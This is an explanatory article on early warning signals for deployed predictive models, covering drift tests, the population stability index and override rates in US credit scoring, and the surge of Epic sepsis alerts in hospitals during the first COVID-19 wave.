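# Early warning signals for deployed AI: confidence shift, embedding drift and override rates before outcomes are known

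## Why models are watched before outcomes arrive

A deployed machine-learning model makes a prediction about each case it receives, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and people act on that prediction at once. The *outcome*, or label, is what turns out to be true, such as whether the borrower defaulted or the patient had pneumonia, and it often arrives much later, if at all. Models can get worse in service because the population changes, a data feed breaks, or the disease itself changes. An operator can notice this by counting errors if outcomes arrive quickly, but otherwise has only *pre-outcome signals*, which are quantities computed from the running system before outcomes arrive.

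### How long the wait is

Credit scores built on US credit reports predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days or more behind on any obligation in the 24 months after scoring, according to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*. The developers of that company's score took borrowers' characteristics from June 2003 credit files and measured repayment as of June 2005, according to the Federal Reserve. Some defaults show up within months, but the full count for loans granted in January 2026 comes in January 2028. If the score becomes inaccurate in the meantime, the lender keeps refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who cannot.

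Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical predictions. If a model wrongly clears a patient, the patient goes home untreated, and the confirmed diagnosis that would reveal the mistake may come only after the disease has advanced.

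Some outcomes never enter any record. To build its score, FICO compares a person's credit file at two dates 24 months apart, and FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that only people with some repayment history in between can count as good or bad payers. An applicant whom every lender turned down may have no such history, so if the score was wrong about that person, nothing in the data will ever show it. (The model's own use can also distort the outcomes that do arrive.)

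The US standards agency NIST treats monitoring deployed AI as an open problem. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists missing outcome data and the difficulty of detecting performance loss among the barriers practitioners face. There is also little evidence on how well the proposed remedies work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live production.

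### Three families of signal

The easiest signals to collect come from the model's own outputs. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, called the model's *confidence*. An operator can track the average confidence from week to week, the spread of the scores, or the share of cases the model flags.

Other signals come from the inputs. Raw images and texts are hard to compare in bulk, but a neural network internally converts each one into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings. If this month's embeddings fall in a different region from last year's, the model is receiving a different kind of case.

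The remaining signals come from the people who use the model. Doctors, loan officers and social workers can usually reject or change a model's recommendations, and the *override rate* is the share that they reject or change. A rise may mean that the model has got worse, but it may also result from new staff or a new policy.

### Windows, tests and alarms

The definitions use an invented example, in which a hospital runs a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays. For simplicity, each X-ray either shows a shadow or doesn't. The model assigns a 50% probability of pneumonia to X-rays with a shadow and 1.2% to those without, and it flags any X-ray at 50% or above. In its first month, doctors checked every answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 had pneumonia. The model flagged 180 X-rays, 90 of them correctly, and cleared 820, 810 of them correctly, so its accuracy was 90%.

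That first month is the *reference window*, the batch of cases from a time when the model was known to work. A *drift test* checks whether recent cases come from the same distribution as the reference window. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the general form as δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, where δ is some measure of distance between the two distributions and ε is the threshold above which the test reports a shift. If 42% of this month's films show a shadow, against 18% in the reference window, any reasonable test will report a shift.

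In experiments on satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows of recent cases generally detected shifts more reliably but delayed the result because more cases had to accumulate. A hospital that takes 50 films a day, for example, needs 20 days to fill a window of 1,000. The result also depends on which features are compared. *What Changed?* (2026) points out that any feature that only rises with time, such as a running record number, will separate two windows even when nothing of interest has changed.

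An *alarm* is a signal crossing its threshold. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule from factory quality control that sets the threshold three standard deviations from the reference mean. The pneumonia model flags 180 films in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the rule raises an alarm at 217. Alarm thresholds can produce more false alarms than intended. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring method for decision systems built on language models, used alarm levels set for at most 5% false alarms on simulated data, but several detectors then fired on 6 to 10% of fresh streams in which nothing had shifted.

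An alarm is *false* if the performance it is meant to protect has not worsened, even if the shift is real. Suppose shadowed films rise from 18% to 28% of the total while a shadow still means pneumonia half the time. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If shadowed films drop to 8% instead, accuracy rises to 95%. A drift test that measures only the size of the change gives the same reading in both cases. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that the loss of accuracy equals the average of (r − 1) × error over the reference cases. Here r is a case's new frequency divided by its old one, and error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so only the cases the model gets wrong contribute to the sum.

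*Lead time* is how much earlier a signal raises an alarm than labelled outcomes would have. If the share of flagged films crosses its limit on 10 March and confirmed diagnoses would have revealed the same problem on 10 June, the lead time is three months. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health application with a detector that relies on outcomes. It fires when precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, drops more than 5% below its baseline. The detector fired shortly after the decline began when outcomes were available instantly, but did not fire within the simulation's 20 steps when they arrived a month late.

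### What counts as getting worse

Accuracy is the simplest measure of correctness, but three others are common in this field, and the measures can conflict. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and frequency, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. The pneumonia model meets this standard in its reference month, since half of the films it scored at 50% did show pneumonia. *AUROC*, which measures ranking, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and the pneumonia model has 0.90. The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. A 50% prediction scores 0.25 whether or not the patient is ill, while a 1.2% prediction scores almost 0 if the patient is healthy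 and nearly 1 if the patient is ill. The pneumonia model averages about 0.05 in the reference month.

Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients stayed stable while calibration deteriorated. Anyone monitoring only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed that the risk estimates the models gave doctors had become less accurate.

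### Three kinds of shift

X is the input (the film) and Y is the outcome (pneumonia or not). In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(X) changes but the link P(Y|X) does not. For example, the hospital opens a clinic for retired miners and more films show shadows, from both old scarring and infection, but a shadow is as likely to mean pneumonia as before. In *label shift*, the share of each outcome P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, so cases with the same outcome look as they did before. During a winter outbreak, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but their films look like last year's pneumonia films. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same film calls for a different answer. This could happen if a new infection leaves early films clear, or if new guidelines change what doctors diagnose as pneumonia.

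These categories overlap. During a pneumonia outbreak, more of the people being X-rayed have pneumonia, so a shadow on an X-ray is more likely to mean pneumonia. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) too.

Embedding signals are well suited to detecting covariate shift, and confidence often changes with it. Label shift is harder to detect. In the *SHIFT-JEV* tests, confidence and embedding signals detected a changed mix of classes in only 0 to 1% of streams, because each input still resembled earlier ones and the model's confidence stayed the same. A separate test on the mix of predicted labels did detect the change. For the hospital, that means counting how many films the model flags. Concept shift with unchanged inputs does not affect any of these quantities. When Solozobov injected artificial shifts into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of label-free signals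 caught covariate and mixed shifts in every monitoring window but missed concept shift when the inputs stayed the same. Only the override rate could in principle respond to that kind of shift.

### Two worlds with the same data

The failure is not specific to these signals. Suppose 1,000 films arrive at the hospital in a new month, again 180 with a shadow and 820 without. In world A, nothing has changed. In world B, the new infection has arrived, and 310 of the 820 patients with clear films have pneumonia instead of 10.

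| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Films flagged / cleared | 180 / 820 | 180 / 820 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged films with pneumonia | 90 | 90 |
| Cleared films without pneumonia | 810 | 510 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Any label-free method calculates its result from the reference window, the new films and the model's outputs. These are all identical in the two worlds, so the result is too. If the method estimates accuracy at e percent, its error is |90 − e| points in world A and |60 − e| points in world B. The two errors add up to at least 30 points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 15 points in at least one world. Setting an alarm threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because any threshold that triggers an alarm in world B also triggers one in world A.

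*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) formally states that, without further assumptions, labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine a model's accuracy on the new data only if they also determine P(Y|X) for the new data. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In the paper's example, the same data are compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, but the model's error rate differs between the two.

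In the pneumonia example, suppose the share of shadowed films rises from 18% to 42%. An analyst who assumes label shift takes the model to be still flagging 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of the others. The rise then means that 40% of patients now have pneumonia, and accuracy is still 90%. An analyst who assumes covariate shift uses *importance weighting*, which weights each labelled reference case by how much more or less common its kind of input has become. Shadowed films get a weight of 42/18 and clear films 58/82, which gives an estimated accuracy of 78%. Both calculations are correct, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the assumption, and the analysts can't tell from the films alone which assumption is true.

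More unlabelled data would not settle it either. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for classifiers that return several plausible answers at once. They show that unlimited unlabelled inputs give an increasingly exact estimate of the distribution of inputs but do not determine which outcomes go with them. Assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift, for example, removes this limit by excluding some of the possible worlds. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y|X) is unchanged. Estimates based on the model's own confidence instead assume that the model is still calibrated after the shift, which is false in world B.

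This argument applies only partly to override rates, because it covers only methods confined to the model's inputs and outputs. A doctor at the bedside also has the cough, the fever and the blood test, none of which are in the film. In world B, doctors would keep seeing feverish patients whom the model had cleared, and some would reverse its answer; in world A they would have little reason to. The override rate can therefore differ between the two worlds even when every drift test gives the same result in both. The size of the difference depends on the doctors, and there will be none if they look only at the film or habitually accept whatever the model recommends.

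## Credit scoring: score drift and overrides in US banks

Credit scoring goes back at least to the 1940s, and lenders faced the problem of late outcomes decades before most other users of predictive models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, said in its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that a loan's outcome can take up to 18 to 24 months to become known. The model is already old by then, because its developers fitted it to people who applied two to three years before the bank began using it.

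The OCC divided a bank's monitoring reports into front-end and back-end reports. Front-end reports compare recent applicants with the people whose data the developers used to build the model. They do not require outcomes, so a bank can run them soon after the model goes live. Back-end reports count late payments and defaults, so they require accounts that have had time to age. The OCC described front-end reports as a possible early warning of deterioration, and its first example compared the actual distribution of scores with the expected one.

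The bulletin also describes a problem that this comparison can catch. A bank mails a credit offer to people across an approved range of scores and plans for a certain loss rate on the whole group. Far more people with weak scores accept than the bank expected, and far fewer with strong scores do. Borrowers at each score repay much as the model predicted, yet total losses far exceed the plan. This is covariate shift, and the bank can see it in the respondents' scores as soon as the replies come in, long before the first default.

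### The population stability index

Banks usually measure a change in scores with the *population stability index* (PSI). The bank divides the score range into k bands. It takes q, each band's share of cases in the reference window, and p, the same band's share of recent cases, and computes

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all the bands. A band that grows gives two positive factors and a band that shrinks gives two negative ones, so every change adds to the total and none cancels another. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, along with the cut-offs that banks still use. Below 0.1, Lewis recommended no action. Between 0.1 and 0.25 the bank should investigate, and above 0.25 it may need to rebuild the model. A high reading can have real consequences: according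 to Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, it may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

Take an invented lender with five score bands, each of which held 20% of applicants in the reference window.

| Band | Reference share | Current share | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 20% | 8% | −0.12 | −0.916 | 0.110 |
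| 2 | 20% | 14% | −0.06 | −0.357 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.262 | 0.016 |
| 5 (highest scores) | 20% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.470 | 0.056 |

The products add up to about 0.20, so by Lewis's rule the lender should investigate. But these applicants have moved towards higher scores. If borrowers in the five bands default at rates of 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1%, the lender's expected default rate falls from 4.6% to 3.3%. If the shift is reversed, so that 32% of applicants are in the lowest band and 8% in the highest, the expected default rate rises from 4.6% to 5.9%, and the PSI is again 0.20. The index doesn't show in either case whether the scores have become less accurate, because its formula doesn't use outcomes.

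The population stability index (PSI) helps to measure a loss of accuracy only when a change in the applicants happens to accompany it. Supervisors have sometimes claimed more for the index. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, told examiners in the *Scoring and Modeling* chapter of its 2007 credit card manual that the PSI helps to measure erosion in a model's predictive power.

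The PSI can also miss a loss of accuracy completely. In another of the OCC's examples, a score of 200 originally corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one and later to only 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score rises from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the same thing happens at every score, the model still ranks borrowers correctly and its AUROC barely moves, but its default probabilities are now about half what they should be. If the mix of applicants has not changed, the PSI stays at zero. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a realistic example of such a concept shift, in which inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for people to pay while the characteristics in their files stay the same.

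### How much of the index is chance

Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. The size of this noise follows from a short approximation. When p is close to q, ln(p / q) is roughly (p − q) / q, and the PSI becomes roughly Σ (p − q)² / q. That is the ordinary chi-squared statistic divided by the sample size. With n recent cases and m reference cases, and no drift,

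PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(k − 1)

where χ²(k − 1) is a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is k − 1. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, studied this behaviour because banks were applying the cut-offs without reference to error rates. For two samples of equal size, Potgieter and colleagues give the resulting alarm threshold as 2/n times a chi-squared quantile, which agrees with the formula.

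With ten bands and 200 cases in each sample, the population stability index (PSI) averages 9 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09 by chance alone. It passes 0.1 about 35% of the time, so a bank that checked a stable portfolio of this size every month and investigated each reading above 0.1 would open about four investigations a year. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the average is 0.0018, less than a fiftieth of the 0.1 cut-off, and chance produces a reading above 0.004 less than 2% of the time.

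Potgieter and colleagues tested the upper cut-off of 0.25 on a million simulated portfolios for each combination of portfolio size and number of bands, assuming the reference shares were known exactly. With ten bands and no drift, the PSI reached the cut-off in 24% of portfolios with 50 borrowers, 0.9% of those with 100, and practically none of those with 200. The chi-squared formula gives about 19% for 50 borrowers, so it understates the noise in very small samples.

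They also simulated a real shift, with a true index of 0.1, and found that portfolios of 500 borrowers almost never reached 0.25. They count this as a failure of the fixed cut-offs, but this criticism is weaker than the one about small samples. A true index of 0.1 is at the bottom of Lewis's middle range, so a large sample should give a reading near 0.1, which warrants an investigation rather than a new model. Whether a shift of that size warrants more than an investigation depends on how much it costs the bank.

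The size of the reference sample also affects whether a given PSI raises an alarm. One of the real portfolios in the paper, from a large South African financial company, had 50 borrowers in five risk categories. The reference distribution put 10 in each category, and the current counts were 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.31, which by Lewis's rule may mean rebuilding the model. If the reference sample also contained only 50 borrowers, the chi-squared threshold for a 10% false alarm rate is 0.311, and the portfolio just passes. A very large reference sample has little noise, so the threshold drops to about 0.16 and the same counts raise an alarm.

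Chance causes false alarms mainly when a bank tests small groups, such as one branch's applicants or a corporate loan book with fewer than 100 borrowers. Data sets for building scorecards are larger, typically holding between 1,000 and 100,000 observations, according to *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards* (du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie, 2022). Even with 1,000 cases in each sample and ten bands, noise averages only 0.018.

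### Replacing the fixed cut-offs

A significance test adjusts its threshold to the sample size, but in large portfolios it can flag real changes that are too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers were 50% men when it built its model and are 50.5% men now, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Hardly any lender would care about this change, but a standard test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

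They propose two measures that do not use sample size. To calculate the first, the *effect size*, the bank divides each band's change in share, |p − q|, by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, weighting each band by its reference share q. They suggest treating a result above 0.1 as practically important. The second, the *overlapping statistic*, adds up the smaller of p and q in every band to give the proportion of the two distributions that coincides. The effect size is 0.18 and the overlap is 82% for the five-band lender above, compared with 0.01 and 99.5% for the bank with slightly more men.

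The overlap is much easier to explain to a loan committee than a sum of logarithms, but the 0.1 threshold for the effect size is hardly better justified than Lewis's numbers. When du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a portfolio in which six of ten customer characteristics had shifted, a threshold of 0.1 detected only two of the six. They noted that 0.05 would have detected all six, but they could tell this only because they already knew which characteristics had shifted.

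Potgieter and colleagues instead ask the bank to state how large a shift it will tolerate in any category, and then test whether the shift exceeds that tolerance. This rightly leaves the business decision to the bank. But their recommended formula ties the tolerance to sampling error, so the tolerance shrinks as the portfolio grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories of 500, their settings allow a shift of about 15 borrowers per category. One real portfolio of this kind, whose categories held between 440 and 572 borrowers, was rated red, the level at which they would rebuild the model. Its PSI was 0.0045, and a bank would be unlikely to replace a scorecard over such a small shift.

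Two simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues show a more basic problem that a better threshold would not solve. Both start from the same population of 10,000 customers. In one, two characteristics change a lot but push default risk in opposite directions. In the other, six characteristics change a little, most of them towards higher risk.

| | Two large, offsetting changes | Six small changes |
|---|---|---|
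| Highest finite PSI of any characteristic | 0.205 | 0.024 |
| PSI of the groups by predicted default risk | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Average default risk, before and after | 9.92% to 9.69% | 9.92% to 10.67% |

The highest finite PSI was about eight times larger in the portfolio whose average risk barely changed than in the one that had become riskier. For comparison, drawing a new sample with no underlying change moved average risk from 9.92% to 10.08%. In the riskier portfolio, every characteristic that had shifted had a PSI far below 0.1. The only warning came from outstanding balances, whose distribution had not changed. A few customers fell in a band for very large balances that was empty in the reference data, and dividing by zero made the PSI infinite. Merging sparse bands would prevent the infinite value, but the PSI would still match risk poorly. du Pisanie and colleagues concluded that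 none of the measures they reviewed shows how a change affects the model's overall outcome.

### Overrides

These indices compare one set of application files with another, but loan officers may know things that the file leaves out. A *low-side override* approves an applicant whose score is below the bank's cut-off, and a *high-side override* rejects one whose score is above it.

In 1997 the OCC distinguished three reasons for overriding a scoring model: bank policy for certain kinds of application, information that the model lacks (such as large deposits at the bank), and "gut feeling". The agency told banks to set maximum override rates and to watch the levels closely for signs that a model was missing something important, but it did not prescribe one figure for every bank. In 1999 the trade site BankersOnline told a reader that OCC examiners were rumoured to look for possible discrimination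 when override rates exceeded 10%, but that the examination procedures contained no such number.

The FDIC's 2007 manual treats overrides mainly as a threat to the scoring system. The agency warned that a bank with a great many overrides might as well have no cut-off score and can no longer measure how well the system works. It accepted that override rates may rise for a while after a bank introduces a new system, until staff come to trust it. To check the model itself early, the agency recommended *benchmarking*, which compares a model's outputs with those of another model or data source "before outcomes are actually known". For example, a bank could compare its own score with a credit bureau's. A disagreement doesn't establish which is wrong, so the FDIC told examiners to find out whether management had looked for the cause.

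The Federal Reserve and the OCC gave overrides more weight as evidence in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators consider overrides a sign that a model "is not performing as intended or has limitations" in some respect. If the override rate is high, or if overriding consistently improves results, the model often needs revision or redevelopment. The regulators told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out.

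A hypothetical case shows how the override rate could give a warning. According to the FDIC's manual, when a lender does not report a customer's credit limit, a scoring model may use the highest past balance instead. The customer then appears to be using most of the available credit, and the score falls. Suppose a large card issuer stops reporting limits. Officers at another bank normally approve 5% of applicants below the cut-off, but they start seeing many applicants with steady salaries and clean records whose scores are inexplicably low. Within weeks, this low-side override rate rises to 20%, before any of the new loans has had time to default. The PSI might rise too, but the officers' notes would indicate the cause.

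The bank should calculate the override rates above and below the cut-off separately. If it also has 700 applicants above the cut-off and its officers reject 35 of them, the combined rate rises only from 5% to 9.5%, which looks like a much smaller change. The reasons for the overrides matter as much as the rate, since a sales target could produce the same rise with no fault in the model. Regulators observed in 2011 that users seldom challenge a result that benefits them.

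A bank can calculate its override rate immediately, but it can't yet tell whether the overrides improve its decisions. It learns whether its low-side overrides were wise when those borrowers repay or default, which takes as long as for any other loan. It usually never learns whether its high-side overrides were wise, because it didn't make those loans.

The 2011 guidance also called for "early warning" metrics. The OCC's 1997 bulletin had used the phrase for comparisons of applicants, which need no outcomes, but in 2011 the regulators put early warning metrics under outcomes analysis and wanted them to measure performance from very shortly after a model's introduction. The share of borrowers who miss their first payment would fit that description. It is an outcome, but it is available months before the full default count, and it can reveal a concept shift that leaves the PSI at zero. The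 regulators called these metrics very important complements to *back-testing*, the comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes over the full forecast period, but said that they could not replace it.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has two paragraphs on monitoring, which describe checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. It does not mention overrides or early warning metrics. The frequency of monitoring now depends on the model, whereas the 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year. Benchmarking remains one possible way to assess a model's design. The agencies still value user feedback for future development, but no longer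 treat it as a sign that the current model may be failing.

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the FDIC had set its own threshold for the earlier guidance at $1 billion. The agencies say the new guidance creates no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

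In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies had acted on supervisory experience, industry feedback, advances in modelling, and a wish to fit the approach to each bank's size and risks. It did not explain why the agencies had dropped overrides and early warning metrics from the guidance. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin, which contained the advice on front-end reports and maximum override rates. Banks can still track either signal, but the agencies no longer recommend it in this guidance.

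The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that predicts default. The agencies let each bank choose, through its own risk management, the controls for excluded systems, such as an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. In April they said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

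## Sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, because nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital acted on the volume of alerts, a signal available before patient outcomes were known. It is still unclear whether the model had become less accurate.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die, so a model that detects sepsis before doctors do would be useful.

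### What an alert means

Epic Systems, whose software is used in more than half of US hospitals, built the Epic Sepsis Model from the records of three healthcare organisations, none of them Michigan. The model is a form of logistic regression that adds up weighted items from a patient's electronic record and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100, recalculated every 20 minutes. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, told Piatek that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

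Michigan set its alerts to fire at 6 or above, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. If the model is calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. Frequent false alerts are therefore part of the design, and the hospital accepts them in the hope of catching more cases. (An alert concerns one patient, whereas an alarm from a monitoring signal concerns the model.)

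### Counting the alerts

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The nurses' complaints later led researchers to count alerts at more hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from four health systems between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020 and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so dividing a day's alerts by the number of patients in hospital that day gives the share of patients who set off an alert.

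| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Alerts per day rose by 43%, to 1,363, between the week beginning 21 days before the first COVID-19 case and the week beginning 21 days after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then (6,634), so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. Counting alerts alone would therefore greatly underestimate how much the model's output had changed.

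The raw count would also have given a later warning than the share. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. An alarm threshold three standard deviations above the mean for those weeks would be about 10.3%, which the share passed in the second week of the outbreak. The number of alerts that week was slightly below its normal average. The count came just short of its own threshold, about 1,047, in the third week and passed it in the fourth, around the time Michigan acted. These figures are pooled across hospitals, and one hospital's numbers would be noisier. Wong and colleagues found that the share generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more among small ones.

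Tracking this share takes one division a day, far less work than the drift tests that researchers ran on chest X-rays from the same months. But the share measures only how often the model issues an alert, so it cannot explain an increase.

### Spurious alerts or sicker patients

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, called the Michigan alerts spurious and blamed *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. They attributed the shift to changes in the patients' demographic characteristics (covariate shift) and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept shift). A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection might now come from the coronavirus.

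Four months later, Wong and colleagues offered a more benign explanation. The share of patients with alerts could have risen because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. They acknowledged that they had not evaluated the model's accuracy.

The cancellations can account for only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later week would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14.4%, well below 20.5%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were at higher risk, or from patients whose risk the model overestimated. The first explanation is quite plausible, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

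Singh, who chaired the committee that switched the alerts off and co-wrote both papers, gave Piatek both explanations.

To decide between them, the hospitals would have needed to know which patients had sepsis. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of the alerts before the pandemic were correct, or 114 of the 953. If the extra alerts were as reliable as the old ones, about 164 of the later 1,363 would be correct. If all of the extra alerts were spurious, the number would still be 114, and only 8.4% of alerts would be correct. The hospitals would also have needed to count sepsis cases among patients without alerts, since the proportion of correct alerts can rise simply because sepsis has become more common.

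The wait for this information is much shorter than the two years for a loan. Half of the sepsis patients in Kamran and colleagues' data left hospital within about 11 days of admission. Researchers did carry out such a check on another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of COVID-19 patients. The model identified small groups at high and low risk well, but its low sensitivity limited its use as an early warning.

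Even with complete records, whether an alert was correct depends on what counts as sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a later version, defines sepsis as worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. A culture and at least two doses of antibiotics are enough for an infection to count as suspected. An alert for a COVID-19 patient with failing organs could therefore count as correct if doctors had tested and treated the patient in case bacteria were involved. The same alert would be spurious to someone looking for bacterial sepsis, and Wong, Cao and colleagues noted that many hospitals had built their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. These different definitions may explain some of the disagreement.

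Later evidence suggests that the model's ranking of patients did not collapse. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model separated sepsis from non-sepsis patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This doesn't show that the extra alerts were justified. If COVID-19 added three points to every infected patient's score, their ranking relative to one another would not change, but many more would cross the threshold of 6.

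The same study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A wave of sicker patients could therefore justify more alerts while also making the model less accurate. However, the study compared hospitals with one another, so it does not establish what happened inside any one of them in spring 2020.

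### A steady signal from a weak model

The stable alert share before the pandemic did not show that the model worked. Singh and other researchers tested it on close to 40,000 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, using only scores from before doctors had intervened. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model issued an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight of them to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

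Singh attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Michigan's result was not unusual. A 2026 meta-analysis of outside tests found that the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

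Michigan had no sound reference window because there was no earlier period when the model was known to work. The alert share could have stayed at 9% for years, and the scores could have passed every drift test, while the model kept missing most sepsis cases. The records needed to discover these misses already existed before the pandemic, but the researchers published their results in June 2021, more than a year after the pause.

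Kamran and colleagues then found a more serious weakness. Doctors often act on a suspicion of sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, so a model can look accurate by detecting what the doctors have already done. The original Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. The researchers measured the model's performance on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, using three cut-off times. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

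| Predictions included | AUROC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before criteria were met and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

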